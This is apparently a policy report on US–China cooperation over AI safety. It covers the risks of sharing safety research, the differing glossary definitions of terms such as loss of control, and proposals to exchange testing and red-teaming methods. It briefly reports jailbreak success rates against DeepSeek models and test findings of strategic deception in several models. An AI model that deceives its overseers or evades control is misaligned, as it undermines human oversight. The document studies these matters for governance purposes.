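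The Pakistani case also provides the best argument against sharing. American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had better locks, increasing the overall danger. RAND applied the same reasoning to AI, using the analogy that drivers may go faster once they have seatbelts and brakes. If the Chinese military trusted its AI more, it might use it in more places while the AI was still unreliable. That could start a crisis or cause an accident that spread beyond China, and even if nothing went wrong, China would be a stronger competitor.

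The analogy is loose because many AI safety methods help companies make a product that people want to use, while a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. In that sense, AI safety methods are more sensitive than the locks were.

RAND therefore judged it safer to avoid technical cooperation and talk about governance. Its suggestions were:

- frameworks for managing risk, such as NIST's and one from a Chinese industry alliance;
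- "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises certain precautions if its model shows certain abilities;
- red lines for dangerous capabilities or behaviour;
- experience of setting up and running a government safety institute;
- incident reporting.

Americans might be the ones who learn more from discussing the last of these, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time already required some form of it. RAND conceded that some non-technical topics could also have the seatbelt effect. An organisation that manages its risks well will probably be more willing to use AI in important places, even if no one has shared any code with it. Limiting talks to governance protects technical secrets, but it does not fully answer the Pakistani objection.

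### One test under three schemes

Suppose an American company tests whether an unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in power grid software. The testers use extra tools and training to bring out the model's full ability, and it does well. The company could tell Chinese experts only the result. It could give them the test, including those techniques. Or it could keep the result and the test private and discuss only what score should lead a developer to take precautions.

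None of the three groups of authors worked through this case, but their reasoning implies roughly the following.

| What the company shares | Guest and Williams | Bucknall and colleagues | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result alone | Risky, because it reveals how capable the model is | Unclear, because they rated work on methods; the closest concern is sensitive information, at "moderate" | Less worrying than the test, because it carries little technology |
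| The test and its techniques | Risky, because they could help a rival build the ability | Minimal to moderate risk of helping the rival, moderate risk of exposing other information | Avoid |
| The score that should trigger precautions | Safer | Minimal risk, as a protocol | Preferred |

Guest and Williams and RAND differ most over sharing a test result on its own. Guest and Williams consider this a clear example of unintended capabilities disclosure. RAND was mainly worried about the spread of technology, and pointed out that a developer could use a test of cyberattack skills to train those skills into a model. A score is of little use for that, but RAND's general caution about technical subjects would probably keep scores off the agenda too.

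The verdicts on this example change in two cases. If the US government approves the disclosure, it is no longer unintended, so one of the dangers in the IAPS brief no longer applies, even though the Chinese side learns the same thing. An official delegation can therefore share results that a private expert should withhold. If the Chinese experts want proof of the score, cryptographic methods could provide it. Those methods belong to verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rated as less risky than evaluation, so the same score falls into a safer category even though it reveals just as much.

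In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, Knight and Singer argued that the two countries should discuss how to look for risks but withhold the specifics of what they find. Experts could compare ways of organising red teams, for instance, but would not reveal the tactics that make a model misbehave or the scientific knowledge behind a dangerous threshold. Singer also co-wrote the 2025 paper, and the article offers a more practical version of that paper's conclusion about evaluations. Knight and Singer would allow more discussion of methods than RAND did, and they agree with Guest and Williams about results.

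Under this proposal, a government would learn how its rival runs tests, but not when a new danger appears. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026 will face the same problem, because a useful warning may have to describe what a model can do.

### Does it help to withhold safety knowledge?

One argument for withholding safety research is that some of it has already made AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that would earn high ratings. This makes the model easier to steer, and therefore safer, but also more useful to whoever is steering it. RAND noted that developers could use the technique to instil Communist Party ideology just as well as American values.

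Methods for testing models or checking their safety can also help developers improve them. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers can use this instruction to see the most a model can do, and Bucknall and colleagues reported that developers had since built it into some reasoning models. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, mainly so that people can check whether it is safe. In a few cases it has also inspired more efficient designs, which especially help developers short of advanced chips, as many in China are because of American export controls.

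These cases show that the effect is real, but they are weak evidence of its size. None of the three analyses gives an example of a safety dialogue that leaked something important. The closest evidence in the 2025 paper comes from business, where American joint ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry. Some of the benefit flowed back, as when a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced a neural network design in 2015 that advanced the whole field.

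Those who favour sharing begin with the damage an unsafe Chinese model could do outside China. Knight and Singer cited US government research which found that R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Common jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American ones. The weights of R1-0528 are public, so a criminal in any country can use it. If that gap could be closed with American knowledge, withholding it would leave Americans exposed too.

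Missing knowledge is probably not the main cause, however. Knight and Singer wrote that Chinese regulators and companies had long concentrated on preventing politically sensitive output, although their attention was widening. Human-feedback training and many other safety methods are in the published literature. Bengio and colleagues, who included staff of large American and Chinese AI companies, found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them. If a company has not bothered to use known safeguards, an American engineer's secrets would make little difference. Persuasion and common standards might do more, which supports RAND's preference for non-technical topics, though not for the reason RAND gave.

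Knight and Singer offered a precedent from biology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, the Chinese government punished He, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer attributed these measures to foreign encouragement, though embarrassment at home may explain them equally well. In either case, the remedy was a set of rules, which did not require anyone to share laboratory techniques.

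Both countries lack some of the knowledge needed to safeguard models with downloadable weights. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it or run it without the developer's filters. Bengio and colleagues therefore called for research on removing dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can easily put it back. This research looks like a good candidate for cooperation because it takes abilities away. But it requires access to a model's inner workings, and Knight and Singer wanted to keep any method that requires such access off the agenda. They preferred to discuss external safeguards such as content filters and usage restrictions, which are least effective for downloadable models, their main worry.

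Another argument for sharing is that secrecy only delays discovery. RAND judged that China's skilled researchers would probably discover most of the same things eventually, but that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories sped up. Secrets that depend on academics keeping quiet are also unlikely to last, because researchers in the two countries already work together a good deal. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors.

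The size of the American lead does not settle which topics are safe to discuss. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. If the whole lead is only a few months, a technique that saves a rival two months is valuable, but the rival will probably have it before long anyway.

Bengio and colleagues were more optimistic than the earlier analyses. They wrote that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often benefits every party at "little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. They cited the 2025 paper when they called safety research an area of mutual interest. Bucknall, Bengio and several others worked on both documents. But the 2025 paper did not measure competitive costs, and it rated some of them "moderate". It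 supports the narrower claim that these costs depend on the subject and are probably low for protocols and most kinds of verification.

Countries can also cooperate while exchanging very little. In a Carnegie commentary, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) called for "AI safety in parallel" and described it as modest but vital. This approach fits what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal independently, rather than collaboration, in which they work on it together. Parallel work gives a rival few chances to learn secrets or plant backdoors. But it is less suitable for verification, because a government has little reason to trust a checking system that its rival designed alone.

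## Do shared glossaries of AI terms help the two sides understand each other?

Definitions are among the least sensitive things rivals can exchange, because most come from public documents. The main American and Chinese glossaries of AI terms come from the Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS. They differ in ways that could cause trouble in a negotiation. But neither government appears to have used the glossaries, and several disputes between the countries have little to do with vocabulary.

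### How the dialogue came to write glossaries

In July 2019, Tsinghua's World Peace Forum, a conference on international security, held a session on AI. Brookings staff approached the Chinese organisers afterwards, and the first round of the dialogue took place that October. Xiao Qian of CISS gave this account at a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

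Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, explained the American motive. The program AlphaGo had recently beaten the best players of the board game Go, and people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race. Meserole and colleagues feared that if the two countries built up their AI without communicating, they might stumble into a conflict neither wanted. They also hoped that any norms the two agreed on would spread to other countries, as nuclear non-proliferation norms had.

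The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries and, during the pandemic, online. The participants published nothing for the first few years. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, counted 14 rounds by June 2026. Some participants have had close ties to a government. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been undersecretary of defence for policy under Biden. The Chinese glossary group included two professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

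Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the most useful ones dealt with the ways AI systems fail. If a country believes its rival is unaware of these failures and is rushing ahead, it has a reason to cut corners too, and the memos weakened that reason. Later the participants played war games, sometimes in mixed teams. Throughout, neither team could be sure what the other meant by basic terms, so they set up a group to work on terminology.

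That group discussed its first six terms, mostly about weapons and autonomy, at the ninth round in Munich in February 2024. That April, Kahl and Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, described the method in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams compared the definitions that each government's own agencies had published, rather than looking for a lowest common denominator.

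The glossaries are therefore parallel texts, in which each team writes its own definition of the same term. Xiao had been encouraged by a more ambitious precedent, the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. American and European government experts also have a joint list for AI, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, and even these allies amended 24 terms in its second edition. Parallel texts are quicker to write because neither team has to give way, but they contain no agreed definitions for diplomats to use in a treaty.

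Brookings (2024) published the first American glossary on 30 August 2024. The Chinese group's counterpart was Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Both mainly covered weapons, military command and basic AI vocabulary.

The teams turned to risk at the twelfth round, in Munich on 13–14 February 2025. They put forward 20 risk-related terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to the American glossary on 15 March:

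- catastrophic risk and existential risk;
- controllability and governability;
- intentional and unintentional escalation;
- an "out of control AI-powered military crisis";
- strategic stability;
- dual-use technology.

On 20 January 2026 each institution also published a definition of "loss of control". That makes ten new terms in 17 months, which is slow for a technology that changes this fast.

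### Four terms side by side

The table paraphrases the two groups' definitions. The Chinese entry on loss of control comes from Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), and the other three Chinese entries come from the 2024 glossary.

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it is misaligned or can deceive them, improve itself or copy itself | An AI system does not operate according to the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
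| Controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making and output | Human judgement is part of every stage from research to use, so that people can supervise, suspend or stop a system and keep it within ethical, legal and safety standards |
| Transparency | How much information about a system is available to individuals, from its training data to its intended use | People can clearly understand, explain and trust what a system does, provided this does not harm national interests or those of stakeholders |
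| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it | Two classes: "unacceptable" weapons, which are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human prediction; and "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control |

Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute in Beijing, wrote the Chinese entry on "loss of control." He found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI, so he wrote one, based partly on the government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The second half of his definition is very close to the American one, and negotiators could probably adopt that half with little argument.

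The first half is much wider. Read literally, it covers a delivery robot that goes to the wrong address. Li also included terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case dangerous knowledge has escaped control, but the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks, which Americans would usually call misuse. Suppose the two governments promised to warn each other of any "loss of control". American officials might send a warning only when a system had escaped its operators, while Chinese officials might also expect one when terrorists used AI to learn how to make these weapons. If no warning came, Chinese officials could think the Americans had broken their promise.

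Li added a legal question that the American entry does not raise. International lawyers have two tests of whether a state controls an armed group. Under "effective control", the state must have directly ordered the acts in question. Under "overall control", the state need only help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, in addition to financing, training or equipping it. Li suggested that both tests could apply to AI systems by analogy. If a government's AI agent damaged a foreign power grid without orders, the government could deny responsibility more easily under "effective control" than under "overall control". American negotiators who came to discuss misaligned software might therefore end up discussing liability too.

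Both groups want people to be able to switch a system off. The Chinese experts include this under "controllability", while the American experts put it under a separate term, "governability". The American definition of controllability begins with understanding how a system makes decisions, which is a demanding standard because nobody can fully explain the decisions of today's large models. The Chinese definition asks for human supervision, compliance with the law and a person who is ultimately responsible, so a Chinese company could meet it with a model whose inner workings nobody understands.

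The reference to legal standards also matters, because Chinese law regulates what a chatbot may say about politics. If the two countries agreed to test models for "controllability", the Chinese testers might reasonably check how a model answers politically sensitive questions, and the Americans would object.

The Chinese definition of transparency includes an exception for national interests. If both governments promised to be transparent about their tests of frontier models, Chinese officials could withhold a result on those grounds and still say they had kept the promise. American officials would withhold some results too, but under the American definition they would need to negotiate an exception first. Both governments might benefit from writing an exception down openly, since each has secrets to protect and an exception that only one of them had noticed would cause more resentment.

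The Chinese categories of autonomous weapons come from a working paper that China's government submitted to the United Nations in 2022. A weapon is "unacceptable" only if it has all five of the listed characteristics, so a weapon with a working off-switch doesn't qualify. Many weapons that are autonomous under the American definition would be acceptable under the Chinese one. The two governments could therefore ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" and give up almost nothing, while the public believed they had banned autonomous weapons in general.

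The American experts also set numerical thresholds for the gravest risks. Their glossary defines an event as "existential" if it permanently harms at least 20 per cent of the world's population or immediately makes at least half of the world's infrastructure or liveable environment unusable, even temporarily. "Catastrophic" applies the same thresholds to a single nation. A long blackout could thus be catastrophic with few deaths, and an existential event need not come close to human extinction. The Chinese framework that Li quoted refers to risks that threaten humanity's "survival and development" and gives no threshold. A Chinese official who heard an American warn of an existential risk could easily imagine something much worse than the American meant, or dismiss the warning as science fiction.

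It is not always clear whose views these definitions represent. Brookings drew on government publications where it could, especially Pentagon directives, but said that none of its definitions was official. The Chinese group had fewer such publications to draw on. Jacquelyn Schneider, an American participant who designed many of the war games, said in 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the dialogue was still waiting for similar statements from China. The Chinese glossary helps fill that gap for foreign readers, but its entries on transparency and controllability cite no official source, so an American negotiator should treat them as informed guesses about Beijing's position.

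### The agenda of April 2024 and what participants claim

Kahl and Hass drew a wider agenda from the dialogue a few weeks before the official talks in Geneva. They wanted the governments to discuss three groups of problems:

- **Military AI.** How can the two countries avoid unintended escalation by keeping people in charge of AI-enabled systems and applying international law to them?
- **Shared vulnerabilities.** AI could help attackers disrupt hospitals, dams, water treatment, electricity grids or air traffic control, or help someone develop and release a dangerous pathogen.
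- **Deepfakes and other synthetic media.** How can a government find out who made a forged video and why? Should AI developers have to watermark their output? What may states do with AI in information operations, and whom should a government call when a fake from one country starts to circulate in the other?

The items on infrastructure and pathogens have remained the most relevant. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded two years later, Hass thought cyber threats to infrastructure were among the two governments' main concerns. His colleague R. David Edelman added that Chinese participants were also worried about AI and biological weapons. By then the dialogue had also taken up misuse of AI by non-state actors, which Lu, Xiao and colleagues cover in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026). Bessent has not named deepfakes among the specific subjects for the official dialogue, although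 CISS researchers still write about them.

Kahl and Hass also wrote that the experts had come to agree that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with international law, in particular the principles of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain). The experts also agreed that people, not machines, should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

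Biden and Xi endorsed the nuclear principle in November 2024, and at the webinar two months later Kahl was proud of it. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, credited the presidents' progress to the glossary's publication. This is unlikely, because the experts already shared the principle in April 2024, four months before the glossary appeared, and the governments could have reached the same idea directly through the Geneva talks in May. The dialogue may well have helped lead to the endorsement, but there is no good reason to credit the glossary in particular.

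Xiao was more modest. She believed the dialogue had met its original aims of building a channel and some trust among experts, but admitted that tension between the countries had made progress difficult and somewhat limited. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined through the terminology group, valued the discussions more than the published definitions. She thought that working out why the two teams defined a term differently showed each how the other saw the risk, and gave them something to talk about when other subjects became too difficult. This is believable, and would be true even if no official ever read the glossaries. It also means that much of the benefit stays with the few dozen people who took part.

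### "Controllable" and "super intelligence"

The best evidence that definitions matter comes from words that both governments approve of but may read differently. Chinese policy documents often call for AI that is *anquan* ("safe" or "secure") and "controllable". The English wording varies between "safe, reliable, and controllable" in Li's entry and "secure, reliable, manageable" in the Chinese government's paper on weapons, as quoted in the 2024 glossary.

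An American reader may take a phrase like "secure and controllable AI" to mean that a product should not hurt the people who use it. It can also mean that the state should be able to supervise the product and what it tells people. Both meanings appear in Li's entry, where one passage is about keeping humanity in charge of AI and another is about filters that ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety" of generated content. A joint statement in favour of "secure and controllable AI" would be easy to sign, but each side might later be surprised by how the other used it. A Chinese regulator might cite it to an American company in support of censorship, and Americans might cite it to Chinese officials in support of foreign inspections.

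The name of the technology itself became a problem in September 2026. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept using "artificial intelligence". Trump wanted the change because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound "fake", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

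Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian outlet, puts the White House's claim that the two presidents agreed to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" next to a summary of their talks on 24 September. In that summary, Xi calls both countries major powers in *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, and proposes to continue their dialogue on it. Trump's remarks also appear with the ordinary term. Xi may have accepted the American usage out of politeness, or agreed only that Americans could call the technology what they liked, but the public record does not settle the question.

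Beijing has a practical reason to be wary of the new name. Most researchers use "superintelligence", and its Chinese equivalent *chaoji zhineng*, for AI that greatly surpasses human beings. A Chinese official who adopted the term might seem to be saying that such systems already exist, or that the dialogue is only about them. A proposed limit on "super intelligence" could then mean a ban on one hypothetical kind of system or a rule for every chatbot. The American abbreviation "SI" is also ambiguous, since it already stands for "swarm intelligence" in the 2024 Chinese glossary.

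A one-sentence definition would remove most of this confusion, but the confusion did not prevent an agreement. The two governments announced the same dialogue and the same channel for incidents using different names for the technology, and each evidently knew what the other meant. So they can probably also manage without shared definitions of many less important terms, at least until they have to carry out what they have agreed.

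### Where clearer terms would not help

Governments sometimes prefer a vague term. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, both governments described their relationship as one of "strategic stability". The American glossary defines that term as a temporary condition in which neither country has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. The White House used it for a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity" and presented the summit as a set of practical gains. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the Chinese government was advertising a doctrine. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The presidents might have lost a phrase they both wanted if someone had insisted on the glossary's definition.

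Interests also shape the definitions. Dong, in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?*, argued that scientific uncertainty about AI's dangers had turned risk assessment into "strategic gamesmanship". Americans emphasise existential risks from frontier models, which makes the large American companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Chinese officials call AI safety a "global public good", which supports their case that a few countries should not monopolise the rules. Dong helped to write the Chinese glossary, so she presumably sees some value in the exercise. But if she is right, some differences between the two texts are bargaining positions, and more discussion of terminology will not remove them.

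Two people can also agree on what a risk is and disagree about how much it matters. The newsletter AI Safety in China described a report in which a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in all areas, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. An American official who considered the risk urgent could fully accept Li's definition and still fail to get the subject onto the agenda.

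AGI is a good test of whether definitions help, because the American glossary has no entry for it. At the webinar in January 2025, Hass said that the Chinese participants had been more sceptical than the Americans about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Dong linked this scepticism to a Chinese tradition of seeing intelligence as something people build through experience and never complete, and to investors who expect quick returns. Lu Chuanying, another Chinese participant, doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Xiao said that experts in China were divided.

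By September 2026 the gap between the two sides had narrowed. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026) pointed out that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, were publicly discussing preparations for AGI. Two years of rapid AI progress are a more likely cause of this change than any discussion of terminology. Schneider had suggested earlier, at the webinar, that the label mattered less than whether leaders believed a system was good enough to trust with major strategic decisions.

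The first official talks, held in Geneva in 2024, also failed for reasons that had little to do with definitions. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because the two delegations had not done the diplomatic preparation and arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. A glossary could have helped each delegation understand what the other meant by "controllability", but it would not have shown them that they had come to discuss different things.

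Each glossary team borrowed heavily from its own government's documents, but neither government's statements on the 2026 summits cite the glossaries or adopt their definitions. Brookings expected official policy to supersede its definitions. The American glossary omits "AI incident", the term that officials now need most, although the two governments have promised each other a channel for reporting such events. The people who staff that channel will have to decide quickly whether an event is worth reporting, so an agreed definition would be more useful there than in any joint declaration of principles.

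## Could the two countries share methods for testing AI models?

American and Chinese experts could probably share much about how they test AI models while keeping the results and their most sensitive techniques private. Authors at CNAS, Brookings and Carnegie have recommended such exchanges since 2024, and in November 2026 Bessent said he expected one.

### What there is to share

A country can share some parts of a test without sharing the rest. To test whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, for example, testers need a plan for the experiment, volunteers, tasks, techniques for getting useful answers out of the model, and a rule for interpreting the score. The table lists what two countries could exchange about such a test, from the least revealing to the most.

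| What they share | In this example | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and reporting formats | A standard form for stating which version of the model the testers used, which tools it had and how many attempts they made | Almost nothing about any particular model |
| Test procedures | How to compare volunteers who have AI help with those who don't, and how to keep the laboratory safe | How to run a good test, and also how to extract dangerous help if the description includes the prompts that worked |
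| Risk thresholds | How large the benefit of AI help must be before the developer adds safeguards or delays release | What the other country considers too dangerous |
| Results | How large the benefit was | How capable the model is |
| Joint testing | Experts from both countries test one model together | Potentially everything above, and how skilled the other country's testers are |

The middle of the order is only approximate. Anyone could publish a threshold such as "significant help to an amateur", which reveals less than a detailed procedure would. A threshold that listed the laboratory steps a model must not explain would be far more sensitive, because a weapon-maker could learn from it which steps matter.

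### Who proposes what

Most American proposals ask the two countries to exchange testing procedures. At their San Francisco meeting in November 2023, Biden and Xi committed to form a working group on AI, but five months later their governments had done little to define it. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) suggested that the group share standards and procedures for testing and evaluation, and called this "politically achievable". Both governments had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a British summit, which the group could build on.

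CNAS expected Chinese officials to complain about export controls and Americans to raise the use of AI in human rights abuses. It advised the group to move quickly past these disputes, which the group could not settle. Testing looked more promising because it was mostly a civilian matter. Military AI systems were rare, so testing standards affected far more civilian users, and officials could speak more candidly when security was not under discussion. CNAS also favoured agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, so it did not want to avoid military subjects altogether. The commentary does not rank topics, but its reasoning implies that testing would be easier to discuss than subjects with security implications.

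The argument works well for ordinary faults, such as a medical chatbot that invents drug doses. It is weaker for the tests that now get the most attention, such as whether a commercial model can break into a power grid or help make a nerve agent. Those results matter to intelligence agencies as well as product engineers, and calling the model civilian does not remove the security implications.

Knight and Singer were more specific about procedures in their April 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. They suggested that the countries compare how they set up red-team experiments and extend the experiments to more kinds of threat, for instance by having language models do some of the attacking in place of human experts. They also wanted the countries to discuss how to test models inside applications that write code or browse the web on their own, where new risks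 can emerge.

Their most concrete example is the "wet-lab proxy study". Researchers with different levels of expertise work in a secure laboratory, and the testers measure whether AI help lets them synthesise a compound faster or more accurately than they could with the published literature alone. American and Chinese experts could discuss laboratory security and how to use harmless experiments as stand-ins for dangerous ones, without describing how they get the model to help.

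A test's procedure is hard to separate from its content, as the stand-ins show. A good stand-in has to be difficult in the same ways as the dangerous work, so an expert who explains why an experiment is a suitable substitute also explains something about making the weapon. The two countries could still talk freely about volunteers, statistics and laboratory safety, but someone with a security clearance would probably have to review the rest.

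Knight and Singer propose extending the exchange to safeguards, which currently fail against sophisticated attacks but also block some legitimate requests from cybersecurity researchers and biodefence scientists. Measuring wrongful refusals seems to be one of the safer subjects, since a list of harmless questions a model refused is of little use to an attacker.

MacCarthy and Schonander endorsed the general approach in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They proposed that each country share its testing protocols and red-teaming techniques for a short list of risks. The list includes help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also includes unreliability, such as defective code or mistaken recommendations, where this could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

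According to PYMNTS, MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep export controls, access to American models and open-source development out of the talks. Open-source development will be hard to exclude, because if a test finds a dangerous ability in a model that its developer plans to publish, the testers will want to discuss whether the developer should go ahead.

Joint testing has fewer advocates. In November 2025 a vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, proposed in an opinion piece for China Daily that the countries compare evaluation tools and hold joint red-team exercises. An exercise on an unreleased model would expose it to the rival's best attackers. The teams could avoid this by each testing the same model with public weights and checking whether their tests gave similar results. This would be a practical step towards the "interoperable"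 evaluation that delegates to the Track II meeting on the digital economy had recommended a few weeks earlier.

RAND would have experts share much less, since its "if-then" commitments need thresholds but no exchange of testing techniques.

### What China could contribute

Knight and Singer argued that the value of cooperation is limited by the technical capacity each country brings to it. In the United States, developers test their own models, outside evaluators can also test them, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can draw on the work of both. Knight and Singer thought China lacked comparable means of measuring catastrophic risks.

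Their best evidence of progress was a set of tests from July 2025, in which the Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 large language models in seven areas of frontier risk. The lab identified biological and chemical risks in most of the models and saw warning signs that several would engage in strategic deception. American developers had reported similar problems, which suggests that the Shanghai researchers knew how to look for them.

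The tests show that one Chinese institution could examine a wide range of risks. They do not show that Chinese companies test with the same care. They are also of little use for judging today's models, because developers have released many stronger ones in the 17 months since. The laboratory is also not a regulator. Asia Society described this as a problem in both countries, where the people who know most about testing models often lack regulatory or political authority.

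Chinese regulators have a different kind of experience. Over four years, Sheehan wrote, they had built a system of mandatory registration and testing for companies, with technical standards that experts from industry, universities and government write together. They first used it to control how AI created and spread information online, then applied the same tools to companion chatbots, AI agents and labels on AI-generated content. Sheehan thought Americans could learn from how the system runs, but did not want the United States to copy it. Many parts of it conflict with American ideas of free speech.

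An exchange could therefore benefit both countries. American experts have worked longer on finding dangerous abilities, and Chinese officials know more about getting a whole industry to submit to testing. Sheehan also thought the American lead in testing was far from guaranteed, because Chinese researchers had been very inventive with much less computing power.

The governments would still have to send the right people. Knight and Singer said the 2024 Geneva talks failed because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They proposed bringing in researchers who work outside government but close to it. Chinese researchers could come from the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Britain's AI Security Institute could also discuss risk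 management with each country, which would help when relations between the two were bad.

### Working in parallel

Sheehan assumes that the two governments will not promise each other much. Under his proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each country tests its models and builds safeguards because it considers them necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. Contact between the countries is meant to improve this domestic work. Closer cooperation would have both governments agree to the same measures, such as holding back any model that failed a certain test.

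Sheehan doubted that binding agreements "with real teeth" were possible during such intense competition. He also pointed out that even leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. For now, he thought it mattered far more that each country got better at building AI safely than that they agreed to do the same things. This gap in knowledge would be a reason for caution even between allies, because a treaty signed today might commit both countries to tests that miss the main dangers.

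He recommended several practical steps:

- The governments would share limited information about emerging threats and about the best ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities.
- They would compare approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control.
- Each would explain its rules and safeguards, which foreigners often misunderstand.
- Track II dialogues would handle the less sensitive subjects.

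Binding agreements would be an added benefit. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy similarly suggested starting with methods of assessing and reducing risks, without expecting an agreement at this stage.

Sheehan offered a rule of thumb for technical exchanges. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. If direct technical exchanges seemed too risky, the experts could discuss broader approaches to testing. The rule will not settle close cases, because nobody can measure safety that precisely. The IAPS brief advised more caution than Sheehan's rule about tests for weapons-related abilities.

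Parallel work needs no verification, because neither government has promised the other anything. What the countries can gain from it depends on whether they exchange methods or results. American testers can try a Chinese procedure on an American model and see whether it finds anything, so they don't need to trust the person who described it. But if Chinese officials report that an unreleased model did badly on a hacking test, the Americans can't check the result themselves and have to decide whether to believe it.

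Anyone with enough computing power can rerun a test on a model whose weights are public, and US government researchers have tested the safeguards of DeepSeek's models themselves. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are not, so Americans can check Chinese results more thoroughly than the Chinese can check American ones. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably call an exchange of results lopsided, which is another reason to begin by sharing test procedures.

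Sheehan expected the two countries to learn from the conversation itself. Leaders who know nothing about the other country's testing will assume that it has abandoned safety to win the race. Americans could not simply accept a Chinese official's word that Beijing took a risk "very seriously", but dialogue often reveals whether people have thought hard about a problem. The aim is confidence that the other country understands the problem, since Sheehan considered trust in its intentions unrealistic and unnecessary.

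A well-informed delegation shows that a country has good experts, but not that every company listens to them or that anyone would delay a profitable release because of their findings. The talks could also make matters worse. If American experts found that their Chinese counterparts knew little about a serious risk, they would go home more worried, and some officials might conclude that the United States had to compete harder.

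A promise to hold back models that fail a test would address these doubts more directly, but only if each government could check that the other was keeping it. Before release, the developer may be the only one who sees the scores. If no one else can verify them, the promise would add little to what the countries could learn from parallel work. Sheehan conceded that his approach might not be enough as the technology develops, and that the countries would then have to adapt quickly.

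Sheehan's firmest condition was that the dialogue must not become a negotiation in which China offers to do more on safety in exchange for looser US chip controls. He thought that safety work done as a half-hearted concession would fail, and that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to bargain. The first official session will not have reassured him, since it took place within trade consultations, according to Global Times, and exchanging concessions is normal there.

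### Weak tests and commercial advantage

A shared test could also be too weak. If both governments have to approve a standard, they may settle on one that all their companies already pass, and the companies could then advertise their compliance. A weak test is easy to disguise. Someone who asks a model one dangerous question in plain words will find much less than someone who gives it tools and makes hundreds of attempts, yet both can say they tested for the same risk.

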